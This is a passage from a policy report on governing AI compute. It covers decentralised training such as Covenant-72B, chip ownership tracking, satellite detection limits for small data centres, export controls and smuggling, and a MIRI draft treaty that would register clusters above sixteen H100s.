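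### One company or many volunteers

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that policymakers confuse two arrangements. They define distributed training as one organisation linking several distant data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, and decentralised training as a community pooling its machines without a central coordinator. The two share some techniques but create different problems for regulators.

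Companies link data centres mainly to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP across 23 American sites, joined by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated optical fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Each site would still draw at least 300 megawatts, so officials would almost certainly notice it. They would also know which company to question and could order it to stop. To cover such a run, a rule would mainly need to count the compute used across all the sites together.

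Decentralised training is harder to detect, because a server with eight chips can sit in an ordinary office. But Covenant-72B was easy to find, because its organisers advertised for participants, recorded their activity on a public blockchain and published the model as it trained. A group that wanted secrecy could not recruit strangers this way and would have to rely on people it trusted or buy the hardware itself.

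Data traffic could also help reveal a distributed training run. At nearly 40 gigabytes every 21 minutes, each Covenant participant moved more than 2.5 terabytes a day. This supports Seferis and Fist's argument that a run divided among cloud companies would still produce noticeable traffic. Kryś and colleagues agree that cloud providers might detect such a run from its traffic, but expect this to be difficult unless the providers share information.

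Shutting down a decentralised run could be harder still. If some machines left a fully decentralised network, the rest would reorganise and carry on. Covenant-72B had some of this resilience. About 24 participants were active at a time and only 17 contributed to the average round, so a spare could replace anyone who dropped out. But the run was only partly decentralised, because one validator chose which updates to include and the participants exchanged them through storage run by the American company Cloudflare. A court order to Covenant AI or Cloudflare would probably have at least interrupted the run.

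Covenant AI's founder accused one of Bittensor's founders of controlling the network centrally. If that is true, a government would have someone to approach. After Covenant AI left Bittensor, though, other participants restarted its three projects from the published code, according to BlockEden.xyz, which sells blockchain services. This suggests that closing the organising company may not end a project, although restarting the software is much easier than repeating a 72-billion-parameter run.

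Responsibility is the least settled of the three problems. Covenant-72B's participants contributed less than 7 × 10^21 FLOP each on average, about half of what one H100 supplies in a year. No threshold would cover a contribution that small. Lidin and colleagues could not count the participants exactly, because network identities can change hands. One company, Covenant AI, organised the run and published the model under its own name, so the EU would probably treat it as the provider. If a group published a model anonymously, a regulator might find some of the people who had lent it chips but nobody responsible for testing the model.

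Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralisation is good overall. Decentralisation could prevent a few companies from controlling AI and let hospitals or firms contribute to a model without handing over their private data. They suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and defences improve in the meantime.

### What export controls can still do

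Low-communication training allows the chips to be in different places, but the run still needs at least as many operations as conventional training. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls to remain partly effective. A country with few advanced chips gains no more of them by linking them over the internet, and a company with many can use the same methods. They suggest that controls could also focus on memory speed and on the equipment that connects chips within a server, since low-communication methods still require both.

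Covenant-72B supports this view. Every participant needed at least eight B200s, the kind of advanced data-centre chip that export controls target. Eight B200s are together slightly faster than sixteen H100s, the threshold at which a proposed treaty would require registration. The argument is weaker for Orion's A100s, which date from 2020, and weaker still for gaming cards that people already own.

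## Searching for undeclared chips and data centres

Export controls and inspections work best when officials know where the chips are, but no public record covers all of them. The fullest count comes from Epoch AI, which estimates chip sales from company accounts and looks for data centres in satellite images. By December 2026 it had located a little under half of the world's AI computing power, mostly at very large sites. Sixteen chips in an office use thousands of times less electricity than these sites, and the building would probably look ordinary from the outside.

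### How many chips have a known owner

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to study how well outsiders could find hidden chips. It estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to an owning company. These figures appear to measure computing power rather than count physical chips, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. Epoch compares chips by their top speed on 8-bit numbers, so one Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100s.

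Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of this computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents outside the traced group, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these too, leaving around a million with no known owner, enough for about 62,500 clusters of sixteen H100s.

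Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns chips without tracking individual chips. It starts from manufacturers' revenue and divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. A manufacturer records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers for someone else.

The estimates can be wrong by a lot. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a correction in April 2026, after the researchers found they had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. The double counting had inflated the world total by around a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, which is about as many as Koopmanschap and Barten consider unaccounted for.

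The total is also out of date, since it covers chips sold up to the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents, equal to a tenth of the earlier total.

### How Epoch finds a data centre

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't tell an inspector where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten write that Epoch had located facilities housing 15% of the world's chips. That share comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put its coverage at 44%, across 86 sites, and its *Methodology* gives 46% as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence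 interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because nobody knows the world total exactly.

The researchers usually begin with a news report, company announcement or database that places a data centre in a particular town or county. They then search satellite images of the area for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with large fans, around the building or on its roof; rows of backup generators, usually diesel, beside it; and an electrical substation nearby. Local permits often give the address and the number of generators, because diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit.

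The cooling equipment also gives an estimate of the site's power:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Here IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment uses, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, which their model converts into 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 megawatts by the industry's usual conversion (144,480 / 3 × 4.396 kilowatts). For a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, however, the method gave an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts because the researchers had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another.

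This approach works well for the largest sites. A late November 2026 version of Epoch AI's database covers 96 data centres with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. The average is 157 megawatts, nearly 8,000 times what sixteen H100s draw. Epoch says it probably misses many data centres below 100 megawatts, and that together they could hold a significant amount of computing power. Even some big buildings lack the usual features, such as Amazon's standard data centre, which can house tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious fans outside.

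Epoch chooses to look mainly for large sites, so its coverage does not show how much a determined government could find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using satellite images as an independent check on permits and company statements, and combining them with other methods in any future agreement.

### What a smaller site looks like from outside

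Koopmanschap and Barten examine how these signs change as a site shrinks. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 10 megawatts of power and gives off as much heat. Removing it takes an array of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are only economic above 5 to 10 megawatts. The computers would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, where such equipment looks out of place. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, and the towers on smaller buildings tend to be compact rooftop models.

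A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents draws about 1 megawatt and can use air-cooled chillers, long boxes that also stand outside hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling units look like ordinary commercial air conditioning. The table gives the number of places an inspector might confuse with each size of cluster.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | US commercial buildings with similar equipment | Data centres worldwide with at least this power |
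|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Rare on a building this small | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | About 180,000 (3%) | About 1,325 to 30,000 |
| 100 | 100 kW | Packaged air conditioning | About 2.5 million (43%) | 10,000 to 30,000 |

*Percentages and data-centre counts are from Koopmanschap and Barten. The building counts are own arithmetic, using the 5.9 million American commercial buildings in the 2018 government survey behind the percentages.*

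Electricity records also become less useful for finding data centres as the sites get smaller. A data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, unlike most offices. But at 10 megawatts, smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, and the American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines. At 1 megawatt, the inspector also has to rule out large hospitals and cold stores. Koopmanschap and Barten say that a 100-kilowatt cluster would blend in with millions of mid-size commercial customers in the United States alone.

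That last figure is probably too high. A constant load of 100 kilowatts uses 876,000 kilowatt-hours a year, and American commercial customers buy about 1.4 trillion. Even if every customer had exactly this load, there could be only 1.6 million of them. The real number must be much lower, though hundreds of thousands would still be far too many to inspect. Sixteen H100s would be even harder to notice, because they draw 20 kilowatts, less than the average American commercial building, which draws about 27.

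It is also hard to tell from a steady load what the computers are doing. According to Ansari, training BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or an average of 150 kilowatts. Climate simulations and financial modelling can produce a similar load. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake such work for AI training, and argues that regulators need these error rates before they base decisions on the method.

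The best test of satellite detection was small. Joshua Clymer, an AI researcher, built an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures by whether they show a data centre. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). Four misses are weak evidence of a firm limit, because a classifier that finds half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. False alarms also matter, because wrongly flagging just 1% of American commercial buildings would send inspectors to 59,000 buildings without data centres.

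Other methods are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for starting a search. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but they still photograph only the outside of a building and need permission to fly over it. Sensors can pick up the vibration of cooling machinery, but someone has to place them near the site. Internet traffic reveals little about a cluster under one roof, because the chips exchange their updates over internal cables. A training run spread over the internet, such as Covenant-72B, is more exposed to traffic monitoring.

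Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centres of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable and that the chances of detection drop sharply below that size. They note that the 10,000 figure rests on Clymer's analysis alone, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public research suggests. Deliberate hiding would make detection less likely. They do not consider legal obstacles or what governments would do after finding a violation. These caveats could shift the limit considerably, but a data centre with 10,000 chips is more than 600 times the size of a sixteen-chip cluster.

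### Export controls and gaming cards

If officials cannot see a small cluster, they might still find it through sales records. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The 2023 rule scored each chip by its total processing performance:

score = speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per number

The speed excludes gains from sparsity. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its score is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. A data-centre chip with a score of 4,800 or more needed a licence for China, as did some slower chips that had a lot of computing power for their area.

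The rule treated gaming cards more leniently. A chip that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres was exempt if it scored below 4,800. Above that score, an exception let the exporter notify the Commerce Department before shipping to China instead of applying for a full licence. Nvidia's RTX 5090 performs 1,676 trillion 4-bit operations a second without sparsity, which gives a score of about 6,700. For China, Nvidia designed a slower version, the RTX 5090 D, advertised at 2,375 trillion operations a second with sparsity. Halving that figure to remove the effect of sparsity and multiplying by 4 bits gives a score of 4,750, just inside the exemption.

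The export score therefore affected only the fastest gaming cards, and only at the border. A Chinese buyer could still legally get a card with about 70% of the RTX 5090's score. The controls were meant to limit what Chinese companies could do with large numbers of chips and were not designed to identify who had a few.

Controlled data-centre chips are also hard to track after they are sold. Ansari notes that the controls assume officials can check who is using a chip and detect when a buyer in a third country passes it on, but provide no technical means of doing either. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a report on building security features into AI chips, consider the 2023 definitions a success because they covered the right products. Before then, companies could legally sell slightly modified chips to China. Afterwards, smuggling replaced much of this legal trade.

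### Estimates of smuggling

An early report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, found that smuggling was already happening on a limited scale and might grow. Grunewald and Fist later estimated that smugglers took more than 100,000 A100s and H100s to China in 2024. Epoch AI cites this figure but warns that it is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the total smuggled through 2025 was between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of all the computing power in China.

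The lower end of this range has the most direct support. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The higher figures include an allowance for undetected smuggling, which is reasonable but hard to check. Trade records offer some support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch calls the gap consistent with smuggling, but it isn't proof, because countries also record the same shipment differently for innocent reasons.

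In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. The department said that they and others had used false shipping papers to export, or try to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At around $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips, which is less than 1% of Epoch's median estimate but enough for more than 300 sixteen-chip clusters.

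The Bureau of Industry and Security had about $191 million in its 2025 budget to control exports of every kind. The gap in the Malaysian trade figures alone is about seventeen times that. More money would probably help the bureau catch large operations, which involve front companies, warehouses and big payments. Selling a pair of servers worth half a million dollars leaves far less evidence, and breaks no export rule if the sale is within the United States.

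### Checking a chip's location

Some proposals would have chips report roughly where they are. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × delay / 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,000 kilometres from the server. Real connections are slower than the theoretical limit, so the chip is usually much closer than that.

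The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would require exporters of controlled AI chips to include some form of location check and to report chips that turn up in the wrong place. The check could help detect a shipment meant for Malaysia that went to China. It would not identify the building a chip is in or show whether its owner is training a model. An American with sixteen registered H100s in an American office would pass the check.

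Aarne and Petrie would combine location checks with an international registry of chip owners and a separate processor in each chip. The processor would provide the kind of proof of past use that Belfield and Baker propose. Inspectors would also visit a random sample, but according to Baker's formula, these visits become very expensive for small clusters.

### New chips and old ones

Tracking new chips is easier because few companies can make them. Besides TSMC and ASML, the supply chain depends on three producers of high-bandwidth memory, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Officials could record each chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to an approved data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work even if the rules covered very small clusters, because it tracks individual chips, though small thefts in transit would then matter more. A secret factory for frontier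 chips is currently infeasible because it would be too large and complex.

A chip may have changed hands several times since it was first sold. Barnett adds that smuggled chips have no formal records, and that governments may refuse to let rivals count the chips in military data centres. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on manufacturers' records. They expect it to cover most data-centre chips quickly, because a few multinational companies own them. But they doubt that it could rule out secret government data centres.

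Factory tracking would cover most of the world's computing power within a few years. If the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, chips that existed when tracking began would make up 40% of it after one year and 16% after two. This is reassuring about the largest training runs, which need the newest chips in huge numbers. For small runs, as Barnett points out, the absolute number of untracked chips matters more. If the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 stayed outside the system, they could supply more than a million clusters of sixteen until they wore out. Enforcing a proposed treaty that would register clusters of that size would require finding these chips as well as the new ones.

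None of these plans covers gaming cards. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude them and general-purpose processors from their analysis, and leave open whether someone could use such chips to break an agreement. Aarne and Petrie admit that Nvidia's best gaming cards are not dramatically less powerful for AI than its data-centre chips and may be better value, but would still exempt them. They argue that any company buying enough cards for a large cluster would attract attention, and that training a leading model across many home computers will probably never be feasible. Recalling the cards people already own would be impractical, so restricting new ones would do little to stop a malicious buyer.

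This is a good argument for exempting gaming cards from rules about the largest models. Aarne and Petrie accept that criminals could use the cards to fine-tune and run models, but expect that criminals won't have the weights of powerful models. That expectation is much weaker when companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their models' weights. General-purpose processors are slower at this work, but nearly every computer has one, so a registry of them would have to cover nearly every computer.

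Aarne and Petrie suggest two lighter measures for gaming cards. Officials could ask sellers to prove that a random sample of their cards went to ordinary consumers, or a small tax could encourage manufacturers to sell cards that run only approved software, as game consoles do. Both measures would affect only new cards. If small amounts of computing power did become a serious danger, they expect the world would have to rely on police and intelligence agencies to look for people planning harm instead of trying to find every chip.

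## A proposed treaty that would register clusters of 16 chips

Four researchers at MIRI have proposed searching for small clusters anyway. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains their draft treaty, which would ban large training runs, move most AI chips into monitored buildings and restrict some AI research. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They think current methods would probably lead to that outcome, and that even a 10% chance of it would justify stopping. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) is a short, informal version of the document.

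The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A technical body would run inspections and could change the thresholds for up to thirty days in an emergency. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and expect negotiators to revise them.

### What the treaty would ban

Article IV bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 FLOP, and any further training of an existing model if that training uses more than 10^23 FLOP. Developers need approval before starting a run between 10^22 FLOP and those limits. Runs below 10^22 FLOP are unrestricted.

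To get approval, the developer would have to hand over the training code, give supervised access to the training data and estimate the total compute. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, would check that the code used only methods on an approved list, and each would have to agree in writing. The technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Renting the chips for a run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $14,000, so these rules would apply to projects that a small university group could afford.

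The treaty also counts compute strictly. It includes searches for good training settings if they update a model's parameters, whereas the European Union leaves out failed experiments. The table applies the treaty's limits to runs from earlier sections.

| Training run | Compute | Under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, as trained in 2019 | 9 × 10^20 | Allowed |
| Adapting Olmo 3 to insurance documents | 1.9 × 10^21 | Allowed |
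| Evo, the first version | 1.3 × 10^22 | Needs approval |
| Training Olmo 3 further on sixteen H100s for a year | 2 × 10^23 | Banned |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | Needs approval |
| Olmo 3, initial stage | 1.06 × 10^24 | Banned |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Banned |

*Own application of Article IV. The technical body could make exceptions for safety tests, self-driving cars, medicine and other uses it considered safe, which might cover a DNA model such as Evo.*

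The ban on further training exists because developers have already published strong models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by the middle of 2025. They accept that governments cannot stop people from using published weights, and try only to prevent large modifications. Removing a model's safety training for $200 would therefore remain legal. This fits the treaty's aim, since its drafters do not think the models of 2025 could destroy humanity. However, the treaty would do little about criminals using existing models.

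### Who would have to register

Article V covers any set of chips with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and register each one's location, chip types, serial numbers and connections. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any of the chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

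Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, who say that individuals rarely own that many. Renting them at $2 an hour each costs about $280,000 a year. The usual owners are companies, universities and research institutes, though nobody has published a count of clusters this small. Two standard H100 servers hold exactly 16 chips, which is the limit, so they would not have to be registered. Adding a third in the same building would bring all three under the treaty.

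It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. Every participant in the Covenant-72B run had at least eight B200s, so each would have had to register.

Gaming cards can reach the treaty's limit for much less money than H100s. The treaty lets officials measure a chip by the processing score used in American export controls, which is about 15,800 for an H100 and 6,700 for an RTX 5090. Thirty-eight of the gaming cards would exceed the limit, at a launch price of about $76,000, not counting the computers to hold them. Forty-one would also exceed the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes. The score overstates how well the cards compare with H100s, because it is based on their speed with 4-bit numbers. By 16-bit speed, it would take 76 of them to match sixteen H100s. Read literally, though, the treaty would cover an internet café or animation studio with a few dozen of the newest cards. Scher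 and colleagues leave the exact definition of an AI chip to a later annex, so negotiators could exclude such owners, but they would then have to accept that someone could build a training cluster out of the same cards.

After registration, large data centres could stay where they were, under private ownership, with inspectors on site. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a shared facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could instead buy the chips, or offer cheap electricity to owners who cooperated. Scher and colleagues consider consolidating chips necessary because inspectors cannot verify remotely what today's chips are doing. They expect that developing chips secure enough for remote verification would take two to five years.

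The limit of 16 is a compromise. Sixteen H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years at 50% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, an assumption Scher and colleagues call optimistic. They conclude that someone with an unregistered cluster could break the monitoring rule but would find the main ban somewhat impractical to break. They do not calculate how long it would take to break the ban on further training, but on the same assumption it is 73 days, or about six months at the lower speed used elsewhere in this report. The owner of two servers could therefore break that ban in secret within months.

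The technical body could lower the limit to 8 H100-equivalents, which would slow such an owner. But smaller clusters are harder to find, and Scher and colleagues already expect 16-chip clusters to be challenging. Satellites probably cannot detect clusters near this size, so officials would rely on sales records, interviews with data-centre technicians, informers and undercover officers posing as chip dealers.

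### Inspections and the use of force

Inspectors would watch registered chips continuously. They could install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it gave the same result. They could also slow the connections between chips because, with current methods, training needs much faster connections than inference does. This would let a company keep serving an existing model while making it hard to train a new one. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

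Article X would allow challenge inspections of undeclared sites, and governments would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each country would face at most twenty inspections a year. This might be enough to investigate a few suspected government projects, but checking 1,000 small hidden clusters in one country would take fifty years. The country's own police would have to find those clusters.

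The approval rule is a bigger weakness. A challenge inspection needs consensus on the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each block one on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the treaty is modeled, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. The treaty partly makes up for this by letting the United States and China run their own intelligence operations and by protecting whistleblowers, who could claim asylum abroad.

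A government that blocked an inspection would also invite suspicion, and Article XII allows sanctions against a country that appears to be developing superintelligence. As a last resort, it also allows sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its registered chips first.

### Thresholds in rival proposals

Other proposed treaties would allow much larger training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the draft with three from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre.

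| | 16-chip treaty | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Ban on further training above | 10^23 FLOP | None given | None given | None given |
| Approval or licence above | 10^22 FLOP | None given | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Ban on clusters faster than | None given | None given | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) |
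| Monitoring or licence for clusters faster than | 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s (16 H100s) | None given | 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |

*Thresholds as compiled by Koopmanschap and Barten. The numbers of H100s are own arithmetic at 16-bit speed, rounded. Miotti and colleagues would also require a licence for changes that make a model more capable, whatever the compute.*

Miotti's and Aguirre's bans start at a thousand times the compute of the strictest one, and at ten times the threshold in the American state laws. Neither would affect anyone with ordinary hardware. Under Aguirre's proposal, a cluster just too slow to need a licence could perform 10^25 FLOP in under a year at 40% utilisation. Regulators would have to rely on its owner to report the run honestly, as they do with developers under current American law. Under Miotti's proposal, the fastest unlicensed cluster would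 take about eight years to do the same run.

Scher and colleagues set their limits low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, and they consider a limit set too high far worse than one set too low. They also wanted to leave room for methods to improve between the treaty's drafting and its entry into force, though that room would shrink every year.

### How a falling threshold reaches consumer hardware

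Barnett, who also helped write the treaty, points out that better training methods would weaken it. Developers with monitored chips could train a dangerous model without exceeding the legal limit, so governments would have to lower the limit. People with unmonitored chips could eventually train one too, so governments would then have to monitor smaller clusters.

Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, so the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored shrinks at the same rate. The table starts from 16 H100-equivalents and shows how many chips an owner would need to exceed the limit.

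| Years after the start | Registration limit in H100-equivalents | H100s needed to exceed it | RTX 5090s needed to exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 17 | 38 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 6 | 13 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

*Own arithmetic, measuring gaming cards by the export-control score.*

After one year, any university group with a standard eight-chip server would have to register. After four years, so would anyone who had bought one top gaming card. At Epoch AI's sixfold estimate, the limit would reach gaming cards in a little over two years. The table assumes that 16 is the right limit at the start. If that limit were ten times too strict, governments would have about two more years at the threefold rate.

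Koopmanschap and Barten add that each reduction lets more people break the agreement, which makes enforcement more expensive even for registered chips. Barnett expects compute controls to fail once one consumer card is enough to train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers at all, and think it would be wrong to try.

Waiting for a dangerous model to appear and then restricting it would be harder still. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips may run on only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap hard drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. Even a company that deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival government. Inspectors would then have to control inference on small clusters as well as training on large ones. The treaty is therefore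 meant to keep the compute requirement from falling, which means restricting the research that reduces it.

### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they propose it here partly because steady progress reduces the compute needed for AI. A single invention can also reduce it by as much as several years of normal progress would. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut compute requirements 7.2-fold, or about two years of normal progress. A similar jump could leave inspectors with no time to adjust. A completely different approach to AI might need so little compute that thresholds would never have worked.

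Article VIII covers research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with methods for training models across scattered machines and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work to monitor and which to prohibit. Governments could not fund prohibited research or allow anyone to teach or publish it. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate models, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

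Each run in the nanoGPT speed-run contest stays well inside every hardware limit in the treaty, yet contributors invented the Muon optimizer there, and developers have since used it in very large models. Allowing such contests would leave a source of progress unregulated, but banning them would require governments to police hobbyists who publish short programs online.

To verify the ban, each country would set up an agency that kept in touch with researchers, explained the limits and punished violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted subjects, track where they were employed and place auditors in high-risk organisations. They could also check the code developers submitted for approved training runs, since an unfamiliar and unusually efficient method would probably mean that someone had done forbidden research.

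How practical this is depends on how many people the agencies would have to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them essential to the most advanced models. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may have some basic technical knowledge of AI. If one official could interview 200 people a year, annual interviews would take 25 officials for the company staff, 350 for the conference attendees and 50,000 for every ten million people with basic knowledge.

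The smaller numbers make the ban look feasible against large organised projects. A government that secretly hired a hundred leading researchers would have trouble explaining their absence. Most researchers also want legal jobs and recognition, so cutting off funding and publication would discourage many of them without police work. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, set a precedent by paying former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they would not sell their skills.

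The ban would be much weaker against a few people with ordinary computers, who Scher and colleagues concede could develop a new approach to AI unnoticed. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments may not let rivals into classified programmes. Tracking people would also achieve far less if AI systems could do the research themselves. AI agents have already searched for improvements in the speed-run, although they used data-centre chips that might be detected under the treaty.

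### How invasive the controls would be

Critics object most strongly to the treaty's effect on people who have nothing to do with dangerous AI. Governments can control uranium, which is used mainly for bombs and electricity, without monitoring everyone who uses electricity. Chips are general-purpose, so whoever controls them controls what scientists, businesses and artists can do with their computers. Nobody has found a technical method that blocks only the dangerous uses and keeps the rest private. Critics also fear that an authority powerful enough to run this system could use it to suppress opponents, when democratic institutions in several countries are already under strain. They conclude that strict controls could be more dangerous than the AI they were meant to prevent, though some support export controls and identity checks.

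Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers. They reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, since one to ten people at a private company might control it. They also propose safeguards, such as narrow legal powers and oversight by several countries. Their argument is persuasive for someone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks its makers could control it, but it is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks superintelligence is distant, because the surveillance would begin immediately.

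At 16 H100-equivalents, the critics' objection applies mainly to organisations, since very few individuals would have to register. A company that moved its chips to a monitored building could still use them for most purposes. Sharing training data with foreign inspectors is a more immediate intrusion, particularly for a hospital or a bank. The draft would restrict copying and require every access to be logged, but the data's owner would still have to trust officials from two rival governments. As the limit fell towards one gaming card, the objection would apply to ordinary households too.

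Some supporters of strict controls think governments could avoid that stage without watching everyone. They suggest that chips costing more than about $1,000 should run only programs with a valid digital signature from an approved authority, which the chip itself would check. Phones and game consoles already work roughly this way, and most owners never notice. Regulating a few manufacturers would be much less intrusive than searching homes, and supporters compare the rule to nuclear controls.

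Console makers restrict their own products by choice, and anyone who dislikes this can buy an ordinary computer. A legal requirement would remove that alternative for fast chips, though people could still run what they liked on slower general-purpose processors. A signature shows only that someone approved a program, and many useful programs can be put to almost any use. If an authority approved a standard library for multiplying large tables of numbers, a user could train a model with it, but if it approved only complete tasks, a scientist would need permission for each new experiment. The rule would also not cover cards sold before it took effect, which may work for many years.

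The same supporters believe that governments could slow research without controlling every researcher. They think progress depends on large companies investing in large experiments, so stopping that investment would delay dangerous methods by decades. They expect public disapproval to discourage much of the research, as it does with nuclear weapons, and officials would step in only when someone tried to publish a method that halved the cost of training. Nuclear powers have kept much weapons research secret for decades without monitoring every physicist.

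Sceptics answer that far more people would want to improve AI in their spare time than want to design a bomb. Small experiments need little equipment, and someone might find a much more efficient approach mainly through theory. Sceptics also doubt that nuclear research is so tightly controlled. A team openly building a laser plant to enrich uranium would draw officials' attention, but physicists can freely publish work on new lasers that might make enrichment easier. The lack of a cheap enrichment method may be due more to the difficulty of the physics than to regulation.

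The evidence on AI partly supports both views. Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest gains in efficiency grow with the amount of compute, so stopping large experiments would probably slow progress substantially. Muon and the other speed-run records show that small experiments can also produce methods that work at scale. Governments would therefore gain time by restricting large companies, but they could not know how much, and a treaty meant to last for decades would need a lot.

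### Speech, searches and property

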